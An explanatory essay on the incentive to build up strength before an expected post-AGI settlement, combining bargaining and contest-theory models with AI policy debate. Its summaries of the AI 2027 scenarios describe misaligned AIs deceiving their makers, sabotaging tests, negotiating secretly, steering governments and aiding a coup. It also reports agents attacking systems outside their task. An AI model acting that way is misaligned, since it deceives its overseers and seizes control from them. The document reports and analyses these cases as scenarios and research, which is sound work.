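# Racing for strength before a post-AGI settlement: the incentive, the evidence and the case for committing early

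## What a settlement between AI systems would be, and why strength might set its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some forecasters expect that after AGI, rival AI systems will reach a settlement, or help the states and companies behind them reach one. A settlement is a lasting agreement on who controls which resources, on Earth and in space. The idea matters before AGI exists because companies and states have a reason to build up chips, factories and weapons now if the terms will depend on each side's strength. Some people think a side should respond by building a lead and negotiating from it, and others want the rivals to fix the terms while nobody is ahead.

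*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one such settlement in some detail. The scenario follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China, up to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans in every field, and then splits into two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain catches its best system working toward its own goals, shuts it down, and starts again from a design whose reasoning people can read. By April 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-4, a superintelligence that does what its American overseers want. China's DeepCent-2 is also superhuman, but it is only pretending to serve China. In July 2028 it asks Safer-4 for terms without its makers' knowledge.

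DeepCent-2 is the weaker of the two, with less of everything. The US president has used the Defense Production Act to move most of the computing power of five trailing American companies to OpenBrain, which now holds half the world's AI-relevant compute. In February the American model was speeding up AI research 200-fold and the Chinese model 150-fold, while American cyberattacks slowed the Chinese project by about 40 percent. But China has robot factories and new weapons of its own and has made vague threats of war, and DeepCent-2 is built into its military and advises its government. DeepCent-2 can also offer to betray China, since by its own admission it cares nothing for the country. It wants to gather power and compute and to work on research tasks in space forever.

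The bargaining is quick. Because Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, Safer-4 gets property rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Kokotajlo and colleagues give no percentages, but they say the process that sets the exact split is more like a game-theoretic calculation than a traditional negotiation. DeepCent-2 is also willing to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state in exchange for an extra few percent of the resources.

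Neither AI trusts the other, so they build the enforcement into hardware. Together they design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to uphold the treaty, and chips that can run nothing else. Both countries then replace their old chips in step, under international monitoring. If one side defects when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already obeys the treaty, as well as all of its rival's. Once most chips run Consensus-1, hidden data centers are much less of a worry, because the treaty-bound majority will hunt for them. Safer-4 tells the White House the full plan, while Beijing hears only a decoy version, a peace treaty that gives both countries practically everything they want.

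No one could build a treaty-bound AI today. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect designing one to be easy once someone solves the problem of giving a superintelligence chosen goals, since a method that binds an AI to a company's rulebook should also bind it to a treaty. The whole enforcement scheme depends on solving that problem, which is a big assumption. Even then, they think replacing the old systems would be tricky, because each side would have to check that the other was doing it.

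It is also a story, and its writers say that much of it is guesswork. In the foreword to the web edition, *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project calls it one of many possible futures and says that it recommends none of it. The year in the title was the one the group thought most likely for AGI at the time of publication, though the group put its members' median dates between 2028 and 2035. The slowdown ending calls for extra caution because the group wrote it second and deliberately steered it toward a good outcome.

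The first ending of AI 2027, in which OpenBrain races on, was written without a target outcome, but it also includes a deal. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both now pursuing goals that nobody gave them, persuade their governments to replace them with a single successor. The public believes the successor will serve both countries, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs. Although the two endings reach a settlement by different routes, one team wrote both, so the settlement is only a considered guess by a few well-informed people.

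### Why rivals might divide the stakes instead of fighting

In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project expects an international race to superintelligence to end in war, a deal or effective surrender. It reasons that the leading country will by default gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of nearly everything whatever the others do. It expects the others to push for an agreement to prevent this, which raises the question of why the stronger side would agree.

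Political scientists have long asked much the same question about states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there is a peaceful bargain that both sides would prefer to war. War destroys part of what the sides are fighting over, and a bargain would let them share that part instead. Fearon was arguing against the common view that rational leaders sometimes fight because no such bargain exists.

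Take a prize worth 100. Side A would win a war six times in ten, and the war would cost each side 10. On average, then, fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any peaceful division that gives A more than 50 and less than 70 leaves both of them better off than war. More generally, if A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, A's share can lie anywhere between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. (This assumes that both sides care only about the average outcome and have no special dislike of risk.)

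Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational sides can still fail to reach a bargain. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to bluff about them. The second is the commitment problem, in which one side cannot credibly promise to keep the deal later. If superintelligences turn out to be as able as these writers suppose, they would suffer less from both problems, because they could forecast how a war would go and could build something like Consensus-1.

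Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in an essay called "The Hour I First Believed". He published it on April Fool's Day, which gave him plausible deniability, according to Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*. In the key passage, reproduced in the entry on values handshakes at LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, he imagines a human-made AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meeting an alien AI from the Andromeda galaxy that wants thumbtacks. If they fought, either might be wiped out. Both would have to spend resources on armies instead of paperclips or thumbtacks, and the winner might be too weak to resist a third party. A losing superintelligence might also try something desperate, even destroying the universe. If both can predict who would win, they have no need to fight.

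Two superintelligences, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks, could split the universe. Alexander thought that if they trusted each other, they would have a more attractive option, which he called a value handshake. They would merge into one system that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. If the paperclip AI would win a conflict with 60 percent probability, both would rewrite themselves into a successor they had agreed on beforehand, which makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The successor can use each resource for whatever it suits best, without trade between two owners, and can deal with outsiders as a single party. The race ending of *AI 2027* has a merger of roughly this kind, while the slowdown ending is closer to a partition with effective enforcement.

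For the weaker parent to get its 40 percent from a "60–40 mix", the weights have to govern shares of resources, or the formula has to reward balance. Suppose instead that the child simply maximized 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks, and a ton of matter made equally many of either. The child would make only paperclips, and the weaker parent would get nothing.

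### The bargaining problem

Alexander assumed that the shares would follow the odds of victory. Bargaining theory gives a reason why they might, and shows what conditions that would require.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, introduces the theory with an example in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff the candidate will charge on European goods. The feasible outcomes are the agreements open to them, here every possible tariff rate. The disagreement point is what each side would get if they reached no agreement, in which case the candidate keeps its old tariff and stays outside the Union. The gains from agreement are whatever each side gets above that. An agreement needs everyone's consent and any party can walk out, so no sensible party accepts less than its disagreement payoff.

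This still leaves a range, such as the 50 to 70 in the war example. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, narrowed it to a point by asking what conditions a reasonable solution should meet. Kıbrıs, in a modern statement, lists four. The parties should not settle on an agreement if another would make one of them better off without hurting the other. If their positions are symmetrical, they should get the same. The units in which each party measures its satisfaction should not affect the outcome. And if some options they did not choose become unavailable, they should stick with their choice. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, (*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) × (*u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>), where *u* is a party's payoff from the agreement and *d* is its disagreement payoff.

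Suppose A and B are dividing a prize of 100, and each gets 20 if the talks fail. A then improves its position so that it would get 40 without a deal, while B would still get 20.

| Division (A–B) | Product of gains if both would get 20 | Product of gains if A would get 40, B 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 30 × 30 = 900 | 10 × 30 = 300 |
| 60–40 | 40 × 20 = 800 | 20 × 20 = 400 |
| 70–30 | 50 × 10 = 500 | 30 × 10 = 300 |

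The best division moves from 50–50 to 60–40. The prize has not grown, and A gains from being able to use its new position without ever having to. For a prize of 100 that the sides value in proportion to their shares, A's share is 50 + (*d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)/2, so each extra point of A's disagreement payoff adds half a point to its share. A could also gain by harming B, since cutting B's disagreement payoff from 20 to 0 increases A's share exactly as much as raising A's own from 20 to 40.

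If the alternative to a deal is a war that one side has a 60 percent chance of winning, and fighting would lose each side 10, the disagreement payoffs are 50 and 30. The formula then gives a 60–40 split, the same as in Alexander's handshake. Whenever both sides would lose the same amount by fighting and neither minds risk, Nash's solution gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning.

Nash's first paper does not quite support this use, though, because it covers only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, such as two people trading a book, a ball and a pen. An arms race before a settlement falls under the later theory in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953), which extends the first to situations where threats play a role. In the later theory, each party first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and those choices fix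 the disagreement point.

The better-armed side does not always get the better terms. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, if the candidate country becomes more risk-averse and nothing else changes, the agreed tariff moves from one half to one third, in the Union's favor. The AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) depicts the same effect. Two misaligned AIs, Deep-2 and Agent-4, would probably lose an all-out war against the United States and its AI, Elara-3, yet they get 50 and 25 percent of space, leaving 25 percent for Elara-3 and the people it serves. Elara-3 hates the death and destruction a war would bring and prefers a small, certain share to a gamble. Dislike of war alone can worsen a side's terms, as the arithmetic above shows. If A's losses from war were 30 instead of 10, A's disagreement payoff would drop from 50 to 30 and the division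 would move from 60–40 to 50–50, even with A's chance of winning unchanged.

Strength is best defined as whatever improves a side's disagreement point relative to its rival's. Compute, industry, territory and weapons can all count. Build-up means using up resources to accumulate strength before a settlement. In *AI 2027*, for example, the American president hears the case for a compromise in February 2028 but chooses "We win, they lose" instead, and both countries spend the months before the deal producing robots and weapons.

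A settlement is threat-independent if its terms do not change when a side becomes better able to fight or do harm. The simplest example would be a fixed 50–50 split. If A's disagreement payoff rises from 20 to 40, A still gets 50 under the settlement and still prefers that to walking out. If the payoff rises to 60, A would rather walk out, unless something binds it to the agreement.

Real bargainers may not follow Nash's rule. Kıbrıs points out that such a rule can be read as a description of what negotiators will do or as advice to an arbitrator. The worry about racing depends on the first reading, but experiments with people have not consistently supported any of the standard bargaining models. Some subjects simply looked for an easy division that suited both sides. Superintelligences might calculate more and care less about round numbers, but nobody has been able to test this.

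### Who is bargaining with whom

"A deal" over AI can refer to different kinds of negotiation. Governments can bargain now, with people negotiating for each side. Kokotajlo's team has since published a plan for this, "AI 2040: Plan A", in which the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. In the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the decade before that as a cautious one, spent solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the whole process reversible. Such an agreement governs how fast AI develops and is not a settlement, although governments could also use an agreement today to commit themselves to the terms of a later settlement.

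Governments might instead bargain with each other after AGI, with AI systems advising them. *AI 2027* describes such a summit in June 2028. Some of the American delegates wear earpieces for Safer-4's advice, the Chinese carry laptops connected to DeepCent-2, and in practice the AIs steer both delegations. The Americans say that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to use their own machines to run tests that Safer-4 designed. DeepCent-2 passes, though it may have sabotaged the tests. The Americans ask how long it has been in charge of security at the Chinese data centers, and the talks go nowhere. The parties are formally still two states pursuing their own interests, but China can no longer tell whether its adviser shares those interests.

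A month later the AI systems bargain with each other directly. This changes little for the United States, because Safer-4 wants what its overseers want and reports back to them. But DeepCent-2 bargains for itself, so its disagreement point entirely replaces China's. The factories and missiles that China paid for make a war more damaging for the Americans, which improves the terms DeepCent-2 can ask for. DeepCent-2 uses that advantage to get resources in space for itself. Around 2030, in the same ending, the AIs on both sides help to bring down the Chinese government in a bloodless coup.

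## How an expected settlement rewards building up beforehand

Under Nash's rule, each extra point of a side's disagreement payoff adds half a point to its share. That calculation leaves out the cost of the extra strength and any response by the rival. Chips, factories and weapons are expensive, and the rival can buy them too. How much an expected settlement leads each side to build up depends on what strength costs and how much it changes the terms.

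A small model makes the incentive easier to see. It is an illustration built from standard parts, and its numbers are not estimates of anything in the real AI race. Two sides are going to divide a prize worth *V*. Before they do, each buys an amount of build-up, *g*<sub>1</sub> or *g*<sub>2</sub>, at a cost of 1 per unit. They choose at the same time, they care only about average outcomes, and they have no way to bind themselves to build less. Side 1 then gets this share of the prize, and side 2 gets the rest:

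(1 − λ)/2 + λ × *g*<sub>1</sub>/(*g*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub>)

The strength weight, λ, is the fraction of the prize that the sides divide in proportion to their build-up. They split the rest equally. If side 1 has 60 percent of the combined build-up, it gets 60 percent of the prize when λ is 1, 54 percent when λ is 0.4, and 50 percent when λ is 0.

The fraction at the end is the simplest form of a contest function, which economists use to calculate two sides' odds of victory from their arms. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) describes this family of functions as the field's standard tool. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) combined the fraction with an equal split in the same way, so the model's basic result is already established, in different notation.

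### How much each side builds

Let the prize be 100 and λ be 1, so that strength alone decides the split. Suppose each side has built 4 units. Each gets half the prize and keeps 46 after costs. But side 1 can do better by building 16 units. It would then own 16 of the 20 units, get 80 and keep 64, while side 2 would keep only 16. Side 2's best reply is to build 24 units, which would get it 60 and leave it 36. Side 1's best reply to that is just under 25 units.

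The process stops when both sides have 25 units. One more unit would raise a side's share from 50 to 50.98, a gain of 0.98 for a cost of 1. Dropping a unit would save 1 but lose 1.02. Each side gets 50, as it would have if neither had built anything, but each has spent 25, so together they have used up half the prize.

In general, one more unit of build-up earns side 1 an extra λ*V* × *g*<sub>2</sub>/(*g*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub>)², and side 1 keeps building until this gain falls to 1, the cost of a unit. Side 2 does the same. Because their costs are equal, both build the same amount, *g*, and the condition simplifies to λ*V*/(4*g*) = 1. Each side therefore builds λ*V*/4 and keeps *V*/2 − λ*V*/4.

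| Strength weight (λ) | Each side builds | Each side keeps | Total spent, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The build-up shrinks in proportion to λ, and the sides get the same 50–50 division in every row. They lose the resources they spend keeping up with each other.

Sabotage works too, because only relative strength counts. If side 1 destroyed 40 percent of its rival's 25 units, its share would rise from 50 to 62.5 percent. To get the same share by building, it would need almost 17 more units. The American cyberattacks in *AI 2027* would make sense in this model even if neither side expected to fight.

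More rivals increase the waste. If five equal sides divided the prize of 100 purely by strength, each would spend 16 to get a share of 20, and together they would use up 80.

The figures also depend on how reliably strength turns into victory. Garfinkel and Skaperdas use a more general function, which raises each side's build-up to a power, *m*. When *m* is 1, it gives the simple fraction above. When *m* is smaller, luck matters more and an extra unit of strength adds less to a side's chance of winning, so the build-up drops to *m*λ*V*/4. With *m* at one half and λ at 1, each side builds 12.5 instead of 25. In 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of such functions, even for ordinary wars. There is no record of conflict between superintelligences from which to estimate one, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

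### Why peace may not reduce the build-up

When λ is 1, each side's share of the prize equals its probability of winning a war. To a risk-neutral side, a certain 60 percent of the prize is worth as much as a 60 percent chance of getting all of it. An extra missile that raises that probability by one percentage point is therefore worth as much in a settlement as in a war. Each side arms as heavily for the settlement as it would for a war over the same prize, even though the settlement avoids the fighting.

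Garfinkel and Skaperdas reach the same conclusion in a richer model. Each side divides its resources between making guns and producing goods, and the two sides then either fight over the goods or split them according to their odds of winning. Although fighting destroys some of the goods, the sides make the same number of guns whether they expect to fight or settle. Destruction reduces what a gun can win, but it reduces the value of the goods a side gives up to make the gun in the same proportion, because those goods would also have been at risk in the war.

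Expecting peace can even increase the build-up. Suppose, in the simple model, that a war would destroy a fifth of a prize worth 100. Two sides that expect to fight are competing for the 80 that would be left, so each builds 20 and nets 20 on average. If they instead expect to divide the prize according to their odds of winning a war, they are competing for all 100, so each builds 25 and nets 25. Both are better off with the settlement, but it saves 20 in destruction and together they put half of that into extra strength.

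Strength would count for a little less under Nash's rule in this example. The stronger side expects to win more, so it would also lose more in a war that destroyed a fifth of everything, which weakens its position in the talks. Skaperdas shows that the weight on strength under Nash's rule then equals the fraction of the prize that would survive a war, here 0.8. Each side would build 20, as it would for a war. Other rules of division would give strength different weights.

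### When one side can build more cheaply

Equal rivals both lose from the race, so each would prefer an equal split with no build-up, which leaves it with 50 instead of 25, though a side with an advantage might not.

Suppose side 1 gets *r* units of strength for what side 2 pays for one, perhaps because it has cheaper electricity or better chips. Let λ be 1 again. Side 1 ends up with *r* times as much build-up and gets a share of *r*/(1 + *r*). Both sides spend the same amount, *Vr*/(1 + *r*)², because a 1 percent increase in either side's build-up moves the division equally far. After subtracting this spending, side 1 keeps *V* × *r*²/(1 + *r*)² and side 2 keeps *V*/(1 + *r*)².

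| Side 1's cost advantage (*r*) | Division of the prize | Each side spends | Side 1 keeps | Side 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50–50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 66.7–33.3 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| 2.41 | 70.7–29.3 | 20.7 | 50 | 8.6 |
| 11 | 91.7–8.3 | 7.6 | 84.0 | 0.7 |

A side that can build at half its rival's cost wins two thirds of the prize but spends 22.2 on the build-up, which leaves it worse off than an equal split with no race. Side 1 prefers racing to that split only if *r* is above 1 + √2, or about 2.41, the point where *r*²/(1 + *r*)² equals one half. The threshold is the same for any λ above zero, since a smaller λ shrinks side 1's possible gain and loss from racing by the same factor.

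These results give some support to both camps in the debate. If equal terms are really on offer, racing isn't worthwhile even for a side with a modest lead. But with an elevenfold advantage, side 1 keeps 84 by racing, so it has no reason to accept 50. It might accept other terms, such as a 90–10 split with no build-up, which would leave both sides better off than racing but would be far from equal.

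Being richer or more productive also doesn't necessarily give a side an advantage in building strength. In the guns-and-goods model, a side that makes a gun gives up the goods it could have produced instead. If one side is four times as good at producing goods, it gives up four times as much for each gun, and it receives only a third of the total output under Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formula (with *m* at 1). Similarly, an AI company that could earn a lot by using its chips to serve customers gives up more by holding them back for a contest than a rival with few customers does.

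### Why second place still pays

In a race where the leader takes everything, a side that knows it will come second should spend nothing. The AI race would be like that if the leader gained a decisive strategic advantage. An expected settlement gives the side that is behind a reason to build up its strength beforehand.

When *r* is 11, the weaker side ends up with a twelfth of the combined strength and has no hope of matching its rival. But it would get nothing if it built nothing, and the first unit it spends on build-up brings in about 1.18. It spends 7.6 in total and gets 8.3, a small profit that keeps it in the race. Similarly, DeepCent-2 is the weaker side in *AI 2027* and still gets part of space.

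A weaker side that did not mind risk would spend as much on a one-in-twelve chance of the whole prize as on a certain twelfth of it, so dividing the prize is not quite what keeps it in the race. It drops out when it has little or no chance of winning, as in a contest where the bigger arsenal reliably wins.

Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments*, compared the two situations more closely. Their two sides first invest in capacity, such as military hardware or a legal team. They then either bargain over the prize or spend more on a fight in which the winner takes all of it. When the sides expect to bargain, their investments differ only as much as their costs do. When they expect to fight, the investments of unequal sides move much further apart, and if the early investment matters enough, the weaker side stays out altogether. A much stronger side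 may then prefer the fight, since it can invest less and expects to win more than it would get by bargaining. (The fighting in this model costs effort but destroys nothing, which makes it look better than a war between AI powers would.)

Evenly matched rivals are likely to compete harder when the winner takes everything than when they expect a settlement. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, the build-up grows with *m*, which measures how much the outcome depends on strength rather than luck. Expecting a settlement instead of a fight to the finish could therefore make a close race less intense. It could make a lopsided race more intense by giving the laggards a reason to continue.

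Laggards may also devote a surprisingly large share of their resources to arms. In the guns-and-goods model, if two sides are equally productive but one has resources of 120 and the other 80, each makes 50 guns. That takes 42 percent of the richer side's resources and 62.5 percent of the poorer side's, and they split the output equally. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. He explained that the poorer side gets a relatively higher return from taking goods than from producing them. The exact equality depends on simplifying assumptions, including indifference to risk, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that without them the richer side would come out ahead.

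### Why permanence raises the stakes

So far *V* has been a lump sum, but a settlement divides a stream of benefits. The value of that stream depends on how long the settlement lasts and how much the sides care about later years.

Suppose the disputed resources yield 10 a year, and the sides value each year's benefits 10 percent less than the previous year's. Permanent control is then worth 100 today, and ten years of control is worth about 65. With λ at 1, each side would build 25 before a permanent settlement and about 16 before a ten-year one. If the sides discount the future by only 1 percent a year, ten years of control is worth about 96, but permanent control is worth 1,000. Each side would then build 250 before a permanent settlement, or as much as it can if its limit is lower.

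Permanence therefore matters most to patient actors. Human governments are often not very patient, but an AI system that wanted to gather resources in space forever, as DeepCent-2 does, might hardly discount the future at all.

Political scientists used to think a long future mainly helped cooperation, because a state that expects to deal with its rival for decades has more to lose by cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that it also makes states bargain harder over the terms. In his model, two states must choose between two deals that are both better than none, but each prefers a different one. Both hold out, though the delay hurts them, until one gives in. The threat of retaliation then has to keep them to the agreement. The more the states value the future, the easier the agreement is to enforce. But each state's preferred deal is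 also worth more to it, and giving in today is hardly better than giving in tomorrow, so both hold out longer.

In one of Fearon's numerical examples, the states discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest outcome the model allows, they take one year on average to reach agreement and have about a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year. One side may also give in at once. With a discount rate of 1 percent, the same formula gives an average wait of ten years.

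The drawback of hard bargaining in this model is delay, and the states do not build up any strength while they wait. Fearon's main historical case connects delay with a military build-up. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy could not match American military output indefinitely. Dulles thought the greater military potential of the United States gave the country "its maximum bargaining power", which it should not give up for little in return. Fearon takes this to mean that Dulles considered the arms race expensive but worth continuing, because the Soviets would have to give way first and the eventual terms would be better.

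The memo's reasoning is very close to what an expected AI settlement would encourage, although it concerns bargaining between governments. It is also only one case, and it has other explanations. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, so neither side could easily have checked the other's compliance with an agreement. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred the risk of an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could conceivably get. Later events fit Fearon's account better. Once reconnaissance satellites had made checking possible, the main obstacle to the 1972 arms agreement was deciding which missiles to count and how many each side could keep.

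Fearon's other evidence is a broad comparison, which he does not present as a proper test. States can argue for decades over a border or a few islands, as Russia and Japan have over the Kurils, because they expect the result to last. They usually settle quickly when the agreement is short-lived, such as a joint effort to stabilize a currency. The theory is limited here because its model allows only two deals. Under standard theory, bargainers who can propose any division and know everything about each other agree at once, however patient they are. Superintelligences that could predict each other well might therefore skip the standoff, but they would not escape the build-up in the same way, since it happens before the talks start.

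Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found that a conflict becomes more wasteful when the sides value the future more, when resources can grow faster, when the sides start with more, and when fighting is more effective. Their model has two periods, in which each side divides its resources between arms and production, and the better-armed side takes more of the joint product. Because a side's gains in the first period determine its resources in the second, arming early increases both. If AI-run industry can double quickly, as *AI 2027* assumes, an early advantage would compound in the same way.

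Trade can weaken this effect. *Exchange, raiding, and the shadow of the future* (Hausken, 2008) uses a similar two-period model in which the sides can trade goods as well as fight over them. As the future becomes more important, they raid less in the first period relative to the second, which reverses some of Skaperdas and Syropoulos's results. The comparison is not exact, because Hausken also changed how production and fighting work, but it suggests that the pressure to arm early depends partly on having little to gain from trading with the rival in the meantime.

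Renegotiating every few years is not necessarily safer than a permanent settlement. In Skaperdas's repeated version of the bargaining model, the sides have to arm again before every round to protect their positions, while a war would settle the matter for good and end the arming. If war would permanently destroy a fifth of the resource, both sides prefer it once they value the next round at more than a third of the present one. A lasting settlement would avoid the repeated arming, but all of the competition would then come before a single division.

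### What the simple model leaves out

In the model, the two sides build once and at the same time. Real rivals can watch each other for years, so one could hold back and see whether the other follows. This might keep the build-up below λ*V*/4, as long as each could see what the other was doing and respond before the settlement.

In the model, both sides also know exactly what strength costs them and their rival. In practice, a side could easily overrate its own advantage. Suppose side 1 believes it can build strength at a third of its rival's cost. It expects to keep 56 by racing, so it turns down an equal split. If its cost is actually half its rival's, it ends up with about 44.

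In the model, the only harm from building is the money spent. But racing to build more capable AI could also produce a system that nobody controls, as in the first ending of *AI 2027*, and then neither side's people would get their share. A side that took this risk seriously would build less than the formula implies, but probably still too much, because part of the danger it created would fall on its rival.

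Finally, build-up in the model serves only to improve the terms, whereas real data centers also earn money and real factories make things people want. Suppose ordinary use recovers half the cost of each unit, so that strength costs a net 0.5 instead of 1. With λ at 1, each side would then build 50 units instead of 25, but the waste, meaning the spending it never recovers, would still be 25. If ordinary use covered the whole cost, companies would build the data centers even if nobody expected a settlement.

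## The view that a side should build a lead and negotiate from it

In the simple model, equal rivals both lose from a build-up, but a side with a big enough advantage does better by racing than by accepting an equal split. Most people who want the United States to stay ahead in AI argue, more practically, that China will not sign a useful agreement, or keep one, until it has lost hope of catching up.

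One of the most prominent recent statements of this view is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes Claude. It describes two versions of the year 2028, when Anthropic expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip export controls and stopped Chinese labs from training on the output of American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the other, the United States has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for democracies to get "favorable terms with authoritarian states". It supports safety talks with China, but expects them to go best when America has a large advantage.

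Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, explains in more detail how a lead would produce an agreement. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which McGuire wrote before a 2026 summit in Beijing, puts the American lead at eight months and argues that much tighter export controls could extend it to 18 or 24. McGuire argues that if Beijing saw a wide and growing gap, and feared what American AI could do, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for even modest limits on America's. It would also be more likely to comply, because the United States could use its better models to detect cheating and help punish it. McGuire sees two alternatives, letting China catch up and hoping for the best or waiting for an AI version of the Cuban missile crisis, and considers both irresponsible.

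Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, proposed a more extreme version in 2024. His *Situational Awareness* dismissed an early safety treaty as fanciful because, if a few months' lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage, each side would be too tempted to break the treaty and too afraid that the other would. He argued that the United States should instead build a lead of about two years and offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

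Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed an "entente" of democracies in 2024. He developed the idea in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would grow by making membership more attractive and staying outside more disadvantageous until, ideally, the whole world had joined.

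By September the emphasis had changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. His reasons included AI's growing ability to build its successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. His plan ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The plan still aims to preserve America's lead, but now mainly to buy time.

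### Which negotiations these proposals are about

McGuire is writing about talks between governments on AI safety in the next few years, which would not decide who owns what after AGI. Anthropic's "favorable terms" are vaguer. The paper mostly concerns who sets the rules and norms for AI, and it rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. Amodei's coalition is an alliance of sovereign states with conditions for joining, and it does not divide anything up either.

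Only Aschenbrenner's deal comes close to a settlement. It would establish an international order for the period after superintelligence, and it includes some terms on who gets the benefits and who controls the weapons. But it doesn't divide territory, compute or space.

In all these proposals, governments do the bargaining and AI is a tool they control. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sees a contradiction in Amodei's September essay, which warns that AI could escape human control but treats it as an obedient tool of the state when discussing China. This problem is more serious for a post-AGI settlement than for talks next year. A misaligned American AI could use an American lead to bargain for itself, as DeepCent-2 does with China's strength in *AI 2027*.

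### Whether a wider gap would bring China to an agreement

Bargaining theory offers some support for McGuire. Suppose two sides can divide a prize of 100 now or keep racing, which would leave each of them 10 worse off. America expects to finish the race strong enough to get 80, so it will refuse anything below 70 today. China hopes to catch up and expects 50, so it will refuse anything below 40. No division can satisfy both. If a wide American lead convinces China that it would end up with only 20, it will settle for anything above 10, and any division that gives America between 70 and 90 will leave both sides better off than racing.

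This is an example of Fearon's first obstacle, that rivals disagree about their relative strength. But they only need to agree about who is likely to win, and a wide gap is just one way to bring that about. If America became convinced that China would catch up, both sides would accept anything above 40. Better information about each other's progress could therefore create some of the agreement that McGuire wants the lead to create.

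There is little evidence that China is holding out because it hopes to catch up. McGuire's main example is a 2024 US-China meeting on AI safety in Geneva. McGuire says the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* gives a milder account, in which the meeting produced no significant results but the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. We can't infer from one disappointing meeting what China would have done if it had been two years behind.

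China also agreed in 2024, while behind in AI, that a human, not an AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire reasonably replies that this commitment is not a template for one that would constrain China's AI development.

The Cold War doesn't clearly support building a lead before negotiating. McGuire points out that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the Cuban missile crisis, then signed two agreements within nine months. On this account, a terrifying experience changed their minds, not a growing gap between the two sides. Dulles wanted to bargain from strength in 1955, but the agreement to limit missiles came 17 years later, after the Soviet Union had caught up in the number of long-range missiles.

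McGuire also reports that leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army, China's military, describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. They believe that concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese responses to Amodei's September essay express a similar suspicion. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, complained that Amodei accepts the eventual need to cooperate with China while openly trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. These are reactions to an American executive, carried by the state-run *Global Times*, so they are weak evidence of what the Chinese military thinks about arms control.

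If McGuire has described the strategists' view correctly, it is a problem for McGuire's own plan. Strategists who think strong countries use arms control to stay strong are unlikely to be reassured when America widens its lead and then proposes limits. Their fear of American AI might still outweigh their suspicion and lead them to accept. But Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to refuse any agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Goldstein and Salib also favor pressure, but they would threaten it to encourage a mutual deal.

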